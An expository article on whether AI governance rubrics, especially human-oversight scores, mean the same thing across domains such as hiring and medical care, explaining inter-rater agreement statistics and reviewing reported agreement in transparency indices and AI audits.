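# Testing whether AI governance rubrics measure the same constructs across different deployment domains

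## Governance rubrics and the claim that a score means the same everywhere

An AI governance rubric is a scoring scheme for judging how responsibly an organization builds or runs an AI system. It consists of dimensions, the qualities being assessed, such as transparency, accountability or human oversight. Each dimension contains indicators, the individual questions or criteria that a rater scores. Each score level usually has an anchor, a written description of what earns that level. Rules then combine the indicator scores into a score for each dimension, and sometimes into one grade for the whole system.

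Many rubrics use general wording so that they can be applied across deployment domains, the settings in which people use AI systems, such as hiring, lending and medical care. A reader who sees the same human oversight score for a hiring tool and a hospital system will naturally conclude that people oversee the two equally well. That conclusion assumes that the score means the same thing in both domains, an empirical claim that may be false. Psychologists and education researchers have long had to check such claims about tests and questionnaires. They study whether raters agree, measure several qualities by several methods to see whether the results distinguish those qualities, and test for measurement invariance, which means that cases with the same level of a quality get the same distribution of scores in every group.

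### Human oversight, from a word to a pass mark

Many current schemes include human oversight, the part that people play in checking and correcting what a system does. It is among the principles behind a voluntary quality seal in Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026), and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers auditors, regulators and developers a template for documenting oversight and judging whether it is effective and feasible. But raters can't score oversight from the term alone, so someone has to break it down into parts they can score.

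Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), for example, set out a four-layer scheme for VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, in the specification *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. The layers are values (what other rubrics call dimensions), criteria that make each value concrete, indicators, and "observables", which serve as anchors. One transparency indicator is "Is the data's origin documented?" A system earns an A if its developers keep structured datasheets detailing how they handled the data, who collected it and by what method. Gaps and looser notes earn lower grades, and a plain "No" earns a G, the lowest. The scheme treats human oversight as a criterion under accountability, whereas other rubrics score it separately. According to an earlier AI Ethics Impact Group report that the specification quotes, nobody can deduce the lower layers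 from the higher ones, so people have to negotiate them afresh at each level.

For oversight there is less to build on than for data records. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers have done little work on scoring metrics for it, and suggests looking at how much control users have, whether they have adequate training, and whether there are set limits at which a person must step in or the system must stop. An invented indicator along these lines could read "Can a trained person stop or change the system's output before it takes effect?", with these anchors:

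| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can stop or change an output before it takes effect. |
| 1 | Somebody can, but without training or a set procedure. |
| 2 | A trained person reviews outputs at defined points and can override them. |
| 3 | As for 2, and the organization records overrides and checks whether reviewers catch errors. |

Suppose a hiring tool ranks 400 applicants and passes the top 20 to a trained recruiter, who reads those 20 files and can reject anyone. A hospital tool marks suspicious areas on chest scans, and a trained radiologist reads every scan, marked or unmarked, before signing the report. A rater who follows the anchors can reasonably give both systems a 2, and if the buyer's pass mark is 2, both pass. But the radiologist can correct both missed areas and false marks, while the recruiter can undo only the tool's acceptances, because nobody reviews the other 380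 applicants. The rater has made no obvious mistake, since the anchor doesn't cover this difference.

Someone also has to choose the pass mark, and the rubric may not say how. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define no minimum grade and leave companies, users and government bodies to set their own. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of adherence to AI ethics principles, drawn from 257 articles, and found that many came with no guidance for setting a meaningful threshold.

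Even the order of the levels can mislead. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes five levels of "human oversight posture" for organizations. At level 1, staff accept AI outputs without systematic review. At level 3, humans review outputs at defined points before anyone acts on them. At level 4, humans set the intent, the constraints and the procedure for exceptions, and the AI works within them under limited supervision. A buyer who demanded a 4 would therefore be asking for less case-by-case review than a 3 provides. The paper rightly calls its levels analytical categories, not stages of maturity. Its descriptions of levels 4 and 5 are also partly guesswork, since no respondent placed their organization at either level. All the organizations used level 3 by default, one because national defence law required it and another because of its own policy.

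### Applicable everywhere, comparable everywhere

The best-known frameworks are meant to apply very widely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it is now revising, as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". The design aims listed in the framework's *Appendix D* include being "universally applicable to any AI technology and to context-specific use cases" and offering a catalog of outcomes rather than "one-size-fits-all requirements".

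NIST does not promise that results from different sectors will be comparable, and it is openly doubtful about measurement. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) lists as an unsolved problem the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" and on how far such methods apply to different use cases. It warns that metrics may reflect factors unrelated to the impact in question, or miss differences between affected groups and contexts. The agency also declines to prescribe how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on the application. It suggests that users write profiles for particular settings, and NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing as examples but prescribes no template. Two organizations can therefore both follow the framework faithfully and produce documents that cannot be compared.

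ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes by which an organization governs its AI. It applies to "any organization, regardless of size, type and nature" that provides or uses AI products or services (ISO, 2023). On its page about the standard, ISO says the aim is to manage risks and opportunities across an organization, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". If a hospital group and a bank both conform, a reader can infer that both run the required kind of management process. Conformity doesn't show whether a radiologist can overrule a model that reads scans as easily as a loan officer can overrule a credit model, because that depends on the specific applications.

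The European Union's list is the most modest of the three. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) has seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight. The European Commission set up the group in 2018, and the group revised the list after a pilot in 2019, partly to limit adjectives open to interpretation. Organizations may choose the elements that suit their system, or add others, with their sector in mind. According to the group's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results are confidential, rest on the organization's own assessment, and are used only to identify areas for improvement.

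*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applied the list to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system, and found that several questions on human agency and oversight did not apply, because a driver interacts with the car as a whole and has little reason to communicate with each of its many subsystems. An oversight score for SMIRK would therefore rest on different questions from an oversight score for a chatbot, even though both would carry the same label.

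A framework can be applicable everywhere, meaning that assessors in any domain can use it and learn something, without producing results that lie on one scale across domains. For example, a doctor can ask any patient to rate pain from 0 to 10, but one patient's 7 may not equal another's. NIST, ISO and the EU's experts claim that their frameworks are applicable everywhere. Readers add the claim that results are comparable when they use such frameworks to rank systems across sectors.

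VDE comes closer to claiming outright that a score means the same everywhere. Hauschke and Hildebrandt intend their grades for "a wide variety of contexts" and expect consumers, companies and government organizations to use them to compare products, independently of each product's risk. VDE's website says its standards and testing procedures make requirements "measurable and comparable". VDE (2022) explains that the model was the energy label on household appliances. Unlike a governance rubric, that label is based on a quantity with a physical unit, and regulators set its classes separately for each type of appliance, so nobody has to decide whether an A for a refrigerator equals an A for a television.

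Policymakers have reasons to want AI audits that are tailored to each domain and also comparable across domains. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommends that an audit's scope depend on the risk level and deployment sector, among other things, and that broad audits of trustworthiness ideally use replicable, standardized methods. The number of audits about to begin has made the issue more pressing. In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The underlying accord with the White House is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control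 Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies are due to have auditors before they have the standards. People will want to compare the auditors' findings, and general-purpose models are used by recruiters, banks and hospitals.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

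Human oversight is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a score represents. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary from the quantitative social sciences to computing. Researchers measure a construct by operationalizing it, which means choosing things they can observe and linking them to the construct through a measurement model. The model always contains assumptions. In the invented indicator above, the observable facts are a reviewer's training and power to override, and the assumption is that these facts track oversight. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people in computing tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, and that mismatches between the two cause much of the harm described in the literature on algorithmic fairness.

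They start with a person's height, which seems free of such trouble. If h is the true height and ĥₙ is the nth measurement of it, then

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. With a ruler this is usually a fair assumption. With heights that people report on dating websites it fails: both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more reports does nothing to remove an error of that kind, and it spoils precisely the comparison between the groups. Oversight scores can have the same defect. If a set of anchors flatters hiring tools by half a point on average, a hundred extra raters who apply them will reproduce the half point.

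A rule that is the same for everybody can still produce errors that depend on a person's circumstances. Jacobs and Wallach cite Human Rights Watch's work on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up each claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 a month who received one paycheck on March 30 and the next on April 29 could have both counted in the same period, and the system then calculated the benefit as if they earned £2,000 a month. Similarly, a uniform scoring anchor could produce wrong scores in some domains because of how work there is organized.

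They also call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting theories of what it is, depending on context. Oversight may well be similar. If hospital regulators think of it as a check on each decision and lenders think of it as a customer's right to have a refusal reconsidered, they disagree about values, and better measurement can expose that disagreement but not settle it.

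Two properties determine how much to trust a measurement. One is reliability, the consistency of its scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes Jacobs and Wallach's version as stability over time, but for a rubric, consistency between raters matters at least as much. Truong and Koyejo define reliability more generally in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being evaluated rather than from test items and noise. They also point out that a systematic bias can be reliable. If every rater leans the same way, a reliability analysis will miss it.

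Validity is how well scores capture the construct. It has several parts, including content validity (the indicators cover every relevant aspect), convergent validity (scores agree with other measures of the same construct) and predictive validity (scores predict what the construct should predict). According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and dependent on context. Good evidence that a rubric is valid in hospitals therefore does not, on its own, validate it for hiring.

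*The Hidden Governance in AI*, by Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan in The Regulatory Review, discusses EVAAS, a commercial system that estimates the quality of teachers from changes in their students' test scores. Drawing on examples from the writer Cathy O'Neil, Jacobs and Mulligan describe a score that could go from 6 to 96 out of 100 within a year, which is a problem of reliability, and scores that conflicted with teaching awards and community support, which is a problem of convergent validity. Teachers in under-resourced districts also got systematically lower scores, more likely because of other social conditions than because of their teaching. Jacobs and Mulligan class this as a failure of discriminant validity, the requirement that a score not reflect things it isn't meant to measure. This failure is the closest parallel to the problem of domains, since the setting changes the score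 while the quality being measured may be unchanged. They also argue that defining and operationalizing a concept is an act of governance. In a governance rubric, whoever writes the anchors for oversight decides what counts as overseeing an AI system, in recruitment as well as in radiology.

### Four premises behind the comparison

A reader must make four assumptions to conclude that the hiring tool and the hospital tool have the same amount of oversight because both scored 2.

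1. Raters agree. A stricter rater might count the 380 rejections as outputs that nobody reviewed, and give the hiring tool a 0 where a colleague gives a 2. An inter-rater reliability study tests this premise. Several raters score the same cases independently, and the researchers calculate their agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance.

2. The dimensions are distinct, and the scores are not products of the method. A thick and well-written policy file may impress a rater into marking up oversight, transparency and accountability all at once. A multitrait-multimethod study tests this premise by measuring several dimensions in several ways, for instance through documents, interviews and technical tests, and checking whether scores follow the dimension or the way of measuring it.

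3. Each indicator relates to its dimension in the same way in every domain. A log of overrides might be a strong sign of real oversight in a hospital that keeps one by choice, and almost no sign of it in a sector where every firm must keep one by law. Tests of measurement invariance check this premise by comparing, across domains, how much the indicator's score rises as the construct rises.

4. A given score marks the same level in every domain. The recruiter and the radiologist put this one in doubt. Stricter tests of measurement invariance check whether systems with equal oversight get equal expected scores wherever they operate, and studies of differential item functioning put the same question to one indicator at a time.

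Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. Two raters may agree completely that both tools earn a 2 even if the fourth premise is false, so high agreement is little evidence for it. If only the fourth fails, the rubric can still rank tools within hiring or within hospitals, but ranking the two groups together or giving them a shared pass mark is unsafe. If the third fails, a one-point gain may represent a large improvement in one domain and a trivial one in another. If the second fails, a company's profile of strengths and weaknesses may be one general impression under several names. A failure of the first undermines all of these uses, including rankings within a single domain.

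Even a rubric that satisfied all four premises would not determine how much oversight each domain needs. NIST's refusal to prescribe a single risk tolerance is therefore compatible with a common scale, and a regulator could require a 3 from hospitals and a 2 from recruiters and still compare their scores. But if the third or fourth premise were false, the regulator could not safely assume that hospitals scoring 3 had more oversight than recruiters scoring 2.

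## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between independent raters is percentage agreement, the share of their scores that match. It is easy to understand but can be high even when raters have not checked the evidence. For example, if almost every company has a privacy policy, two raters might tick "yes" for every company without reading any documents, and they would agree every time.

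### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that discounts such matches. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) quotes his description of it as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed share of matching scores and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

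The correction can be large. Two researchers gave ten AI developers a 0 or a 1 on each of 100 indicators for Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and their scores matched 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.852 - 0.67}{1 - 0.67} \approx 0.55$$

Chance alone would have produced matches on about 55% of the scores. The raters matched on about 85%, which is 30 of the 45 percentage points possible above chance, or two thirds.

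The 55% depends on how often each rater awards a point. For yes/no scores, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the formula

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases to which the two raters answer yes. Two raters who each say yes a third of the time would both say yes by chance in 1/9 of cases and both say no in 4/9, for a total of 56%.

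The word "chance" is a little misleading, since nobody observes raters guessing. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the chance term comes from a model of how raters would have distributed their scores without the agreement of interest. Cohen's model keeps each rater's own distribution of scores, so a lenient rater stays lenient. Other coefficients use other models, so the same ratings can produce quite different values.

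Many papers describe kappa in words, using bands that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that kappa depends so heavily on the data that researchers can compare its values between studies only in broad terms. A level of agreement that suffices in one setting may be too low in another.

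### Weighted kappa

Basic kappa treats all disagreements equally. On a four-level scale, scores of 1 and 2 lower it as much as scores of 1 and 4. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the gap between the scores. Linear weights make the penalty equal to the gap, and quadratic weights make it equal to the square of the gap, so under quadratic weights a gap of three levels gets nine times the penalty of a gap of one. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

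A very small study shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, classified twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while people are using them, such as rate limits and filters on outputs, and rated each from 1 (currently deployable) to 4 (speculative). An engineer who had seen neither the paper nor Ansari's ratings then rated seven of the mechanisms, which Ansari had picked at random. They both gave a 1 to three mechanisms, a 2 to one and a 3 to one. On the remaining two, Ansari gave a 1 and the engineer gave a 2. The ratings yield three different kappas:

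| Weights | Average penalty observed | Average penalty expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.29 | 1.10 | 0.74 |

The observed penalty stays the same because both disagreements were one level wide, which carries a penalty of 1 under every scheme. Weighting raises the penalty expected by chance, because some chance disagreements would be two levels wide, and these carry a penalty of 1 without weights, 2 with linear weights and 4 with quadratic weights. The label for agreement therefore changes from "moderate" to "substantial" even though neither rater has changed a score.

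Ansari handled this well by committing to quadratic weights before comparing the ratings and by reporting all three values. Still, the sample is so small that agreement on one more mechanism would have made the quadratic kappa 0.87. Quadratic weights do not always produce a higher kappa than linear ones. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators reached 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights on one measure, which can happen when a few of the disagreements are large.

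The reasons for a disagreement are often more useful than the coefficient. One of the two disputed mechanisms was cryptographic signing of an AI agent's calls to other software. Ansari called it deployable because two of the four vendors studied already had the core signing function in production. The engineer did not, because the full chain of evidence, which would link calls, arguments and reasoning, was not yet in wide use. The anchor for "currently deployable" allowed both readings, and a developer of the scale could fix that by rewriting one sentence.

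### Krippendorff's alpha and lopsided scores

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Assessment panels are often larger, and their members sometimes skip questions. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with categories, ordered levels or quantities. It has the form

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the average disagreement between raters who scored the same case, and D_e is the disagreement that would result if someone pooled all the scores and dealt them out at random. For unordered categories, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, name alpha and Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient for several raters, as the most flexible measures. Fleiss' kappa is unsuitable when scores are missing, according to Geijer and colleagues.

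Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, used alpha to evaluate TERE4AI, an open source tool that reads a system's documentation and drafts the requirements that the EU's AI Act would place on it. TERE4AI first proposed 15 facts in total about a hiring tool and a medical imaging tool, and five AI ethics experts judged whether each fact was right. They answered yes 62 times out of 72, and a majority endorsed each fact. Alpha was −0.03 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.07).

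Alpha is low here, even though most answers were yes, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. When 86% of all answers are yes, two answers drawn at random from the pool match about 76% of the time. An alpha of −0.03 implies that the experts matched about 75% of the time, so the ten noes did not cluster on particular facts. The answers are decent evidence that the experts found the facts acceptable, but no evidence that they could agree on which ones were bad.

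Alpha can also fall below zero when raters differ in severity. The same experts scored 37 of the drafted requirements for correctness, from 1 to 5. Almost every score was a 4 or a 5, and in 91% of the pairs of scores, both were at least 4 or both were at most 3, yet alpha was −0.13. One expert gave every requirement a 5, while two gave mostly 4s. A consistent difference like this adds disagreement to every case, and the scores varied too little between requirements to offset it.

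Raw agreement would have been just as poor a guide. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also had an AI model score the requirements. On correctness, its scores fell on the same side of the cutoff as the experts' majority in all 37 cases, but a model that gave every requirement a 5 would have matched the majority just as often.

### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over the kappa paradox

Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) had two raters score AI models for satellite imagery and similar data. On one item the raters agreed about 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every model the same answer, because the agreement expected by chance then equals the observed agreement, here 13 in 14. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), on AI harms, reports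 kappas of zero with the same cause.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) offers a cleaner comparison because the same three evaluators did all the scoring, on 57 clinical trials. Pairs of evaluators agreed about 89% of the time on whether a trial had randomized individuals or communities, and kappa was 0.04. (The paper's figure of 84.2% for this item is the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed.) Pairs agreed 87% of the time on whether a trial was of good quality, and kappa was 0.74. Kappa was much lower for randomization because 94% of the answers were "individuals", while the answers on quality split 58 to 42.

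Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. For yes/no scores it is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

where π is the average share of yes answers. This term never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as the scores become lopsided. For the item with 13 matches out of 14, it comes to about 7%, which gives an AC1 of 0.92. In the clinical trials, AC1 was 0.88 for randomization and 0.75 for quality. A related coefficient, AC2, handles ordered levels.

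Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers might always do well to use AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* reports an objection from Werner Vach and Oke Gerke, who stress that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) traces the dispute to Gwet's view that it is unacceptable to calculate chance agreement as though raters had assigned all their scores at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the cases are nearly alike.

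Kraemer's reply is persuasive if a rubric is meant to tell systems apart. A rubric that gives almost every system the same score does that badly, and a low kappa is a reasonable sign of the problem. But if a company wants to know whether another auditor would have reached the same verdict, percentage agreement addresses that question directly, and AC1 stays closer to percentage agreement than kappa does.

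Neither kappa nor AC1 is safe for comparing domains, because both depend on how many systems meet the criterion. If two raters each judge an indicator correctly 90% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 82% of systems in any domain. If half of all hiring tools meet the criterion, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. If 95% of hospital tools meet it, kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.76. A reader would conclude from kappa that hospital tools are harder to judge and from AC1 that they are easier, although the raters are equally accurate in both domains. A study that reports agreement by domain should therefore include the distribution of scores next to each coefficient.

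### Intraclass correlation

When scores are numbers, or levels that researchers are willing to treat as numbers, they can use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases. It exists in several versions, and Geijer and colleagues list four questions for choosing one:

- Do the same raters score every case?
- Are they a sample from a larger pool of raters, or the only raters of interest?
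- Will users rely on one rater's score or on an average?
- Does consistency matter, or absolute agreement?

For a rubric with a pass mark, the important choice is whether the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures consistency or absolute agreement. Suppose one rater gives three systems a 1, a 2 and a 3, and a stricter colleague gives them a 0, a 1 and a 2. They rank the systems identically and always differ by one point, so the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.67. With a pass mark of 2, the lenient rater passes two systems and the strict one passes one. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores would also be 1, which is why Geijer and colleagues warn against using correlation to measure agreement.

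Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all the single-rater versions of the coefficient and comparing them. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are systematically stricter than others. Kappa and alpha do not separate that kind of bias from random disagreement.

The following table summarizes when each coefficient fits.

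| Kind of score | Raters | Coefficient | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered categories | Two | Cohen's kappa | Drops when one answer dominates |
| Ordered levels | Two | Weighted kappa | Depends on the weights, so choose them in advance |
| Any kind, including data with gaps | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha | Drops when one answer dominates, and mixes rater bias with random error |
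| Categories (AC1) or ordered levels (AC2), with one answer dominant | Two or more | Gwet's AC1 or AC2 | Landis and Koch's bands do not apply |
| Numbers, or levels treated as numbers | Two or more, preferably at least three | Intraclass correlation | Means little unless the authors state the version |

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more of these measures, which should point in the same direction.

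### Splitting the variation by source

A single coefficient shows how much raters disagree but not how to reduce the disagreement. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, divides the variation in scores among its sources. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* describes the first stage, the generalizability study. Researchers name the object of measurement, here the AI system, and the facets, which are conditions that could have been different, such as the raters or indicators. They then estimate how much variance each contributes. In the second stage, the decision study, they use those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters or indicators.

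Take an invented rubric for which every rater scores every system. The variance of the scores is 1.00, made up as follows:

- 0.50 comes from real differences between systems.
- 0.10 comes from raters, some of whom are stricter than others across the board.
- 0.40 is the remainder, which includes raters' particular disagreements about particular systems as well as plain noise.

Averaging over n raters divides the last two parts by n and leaves the first intact. The dependability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that reflects the systems, is

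$$\Phi = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + (0.10 + 0.40)/n}$$

The reliability of the score is 0.50 with one rater, 0.67 when two raters' scores are averaged, and 0.80 with four. Each added rater raises it by less, and eight would bring it only to 0.89.

The breakdown also suggests where to spend money. If training made all the raters equally strict, the 0.10 would disappear and the dependability of a single rater's score would rise to 0.56. Hiring a second rater without any training would raise dependability more. A buyer who only wants to rank systems scored by the same raters can ignore the 0.10, since a strict rater lowers every score equally.

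Adding test items can improve dependability more than adding raters. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* reports a decision study for a test of managerial skills. With one rater and three items, dependability was 0.75. Increasing the raters to five would raise it to 0.81, while keeping one rater and using seven items would raise it to 0.85. The result may differ for a governance rubric, but its developers could run a similar study before deciding how many auditors to send.

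According to *Beyond classical metrics*, reliability in this theory is always relative to a stated "universe of generalization", the range of conditions to which someone wants to extend the scores. If all the systems in a study were hospital tools, a dependability of 0.80 applies only to hospital tools. Treating raters as a random sample also assumes that they are interchangeable, which is doubtful if clinicians score the hospital tools and employment lawyers score the hiring tools.

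### What agreement cannot show

Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. Two auditors who both judge human oversight by the thickness of the policy file can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues likewise note that agreement between their experts and the AI model does not imply that the scores captured the intended construct.

Efforts to improve agreement can make a rubric less valid. Raters will nearly always agree on whether an organization has a written oversight policy. They will disagree about whether the reviewer could realistically catch the system's mistakes, but that question is much closer to what a hospital or a job applicant needs to know. A team that deletes every indicator with a low kappa may end up with a rubric that reliably measures only which documents an organization has.

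Raters can also agree within each domain while applying different standards across domains. Suppose two clinicians score hospital tools and give a 2 for oversight only if the hospital can produce records of staff overriding the system, while two employment lawyers score hiring tools and give a 2 on the employer's word. Each pair agrees perfectly, so kappa is 1 in both domains. Kappa is still 1 when the data are pooled, because no clinician scored the same system as a lawyer, so the difference in standards can't appear in any pair of scores.

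Generalizability theory will miss the problem too if the researchers leave domain out of the analysis. Suppose that in the invented rubric, the lawyers' leniency adds one point to every hiring tool's score, and half the systems are hiring tools. The gap between the two groups adds 0.25 to the variance that the analysis attributes to real differences between systems, raising it from 0.50 to 0.75. This error makes a single rater's score look more dependable, raising its dependability estimate from 0.50 to 0.60.

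Researchers can expose this kind of difference by having some raters score systems from both domains. This will not reveal a bias that all the raters share, such as expecting less of recruiters than of radiologists. To detect a shared bias, researchers need evidence other than the raters' overall impressions, such as a count of how many of the system's mistakes the human reviewers catch.

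## How far raters agree when they apply AI governance rubrics

In each of the three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two researchers from its team independently judged whether AI developers had disclosed 100 specific facts about their models and practices. The two scores matched 85.2% of the time in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), and 89.4% in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

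Other teams have measured rater agreement on different material. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had a second assessor regrade 15 security controls in KServe and vLLM, two open source programs for running AI models. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained outside raters grade AI benchmarks on whether they measure eight aspects of how a model works with its users. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two raters sort published reports of AI incidents involving children.

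| What two raters scored | Scale | Same score | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI developers on 100 indicators, 2023 | Yes/no | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 14 AI developers on 100 indicators, 2024 | Yes/no | 85.3% | About 0.70 (estimate) |
| 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, 2025 | Yes/no | 89.4% | About 0.75 (estimate) |
| 2 programs on 15 security controls | 0 to 3 | 60% | 0.41 unweighted, 0.58 linear, 0.73 quadratic |
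| 11 benchmarks on 8 dimensions | 0 to 2 | 92% | 0.85 |
| 150 incidents, by type of harm | Categories | Not stated | 0.73 (alpha) |
| 150 incidents, by type of failure | Categories | Not stated | 0.67 (alpha) |
| 150 incidents, by whether to flag a worst case | Yes/no | Not stated | 0.58 |

The two estimates come from published averages. In 2025 the developers' final scores averaged 40.7 out of 100. Scores had risen by an average of 9.7 points after the companies responded, so the researchers initially awarded about 31% of the points. Two raters who each award 31% will match by chance on about 57% of scores, which puts kappa near 0.75. In 2024 the final average was 58. Chance agreement is between 50% and 51% for any average from 42 to 58, which gives a kappa of about 0.70.

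None of these raters scored a hiring tool or a hospital system for human oversight, so the figures are indirect evidence about rubrics used for that purpose. They are most useful for finding out what makes raters disagree.

### Overlooked evidence and differing interpretations

In the 2023 edition, Bommasani and colleagues traced most disagreements to one researcher overlooking relevant information or to the two researchers interpreting an indicator differently. Results from the 2024 edition suggest that interpretation was the bigger cause. The researchers had searched the web for evidence themselves in 2023, but in 2024 the developers submitted reports that addressed each indicator directly. The standard for awarding a point stayed the same. If overlooked web pages had caused most of the disagreements, agreement should have risen sharply, but it rose by a tenth of a percentage point. This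 is only a rough test, because six of the 14 developers were new and a company that discloses more may also be harder to score.

Agreement rose further in 2025, but the team had rewritten most of the indicators, so the increase may come from clearer questions, easier questions or more experienced raters.

These rates also leave out some of the uncertainty in a company's score, because both raters work from the same evidence. When Wan and colleagues sent the 2025 scores to the companies, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. These responses accounted for most of the average 9.7-point rise in scores, and one company, AI21 Labs, gained 19 points. In 2023, when companies could cite only information that was already public, eight of them contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. A second pair of raters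 reading the original 2025 files would probably have agreed with the first pair and missed the same points. An agreement rate of 89% therefore means that another reader of the same file would usually give the same score, but an auditor who collected a different file might not.

The index's raters also belonged to the team that wrote the indicators, so they could draw on discussions that were not recorded in the written definitions, which an outside auditor could not do. The 2024 edition suggests in a footnote that future scorers come from outside the research team to make the results more reproducible, but team members also scored the 2025 edition.

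### Yes/no questions and graded scales

The index's designers chose yes/no scores partly to reduce subjectivity, reasoning that raters would have less to disagree about if each criterion was narrow and had only two outcomes. They acknowledged that a finer scale could capture information that yes/no scores lose. The security study appears at first to support their choice. Its assessors used four levels and gave the same score only 60% of the time, although they were within one level of each other on 29 of the 30 scores.

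Much of this difference comes simply from the number of levels. Huang and colleagues publish both assessors' scores, so it is possible to convert them into yes/no answers and recalculate the agreement:

| Question | Matching answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which level, from 0 to 3? | 18 of 30 (60%) | 0.41 |
| Is the score at least 1? | 23 of 30 (77%) | 0.52 |
| Is the score at least 2? | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0.63 |

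With a pass mark of 2, the two assessors agreed nearly as often as the transparency index's raters did in 2023, but one control in six still passed with one assessor and failed with the other.

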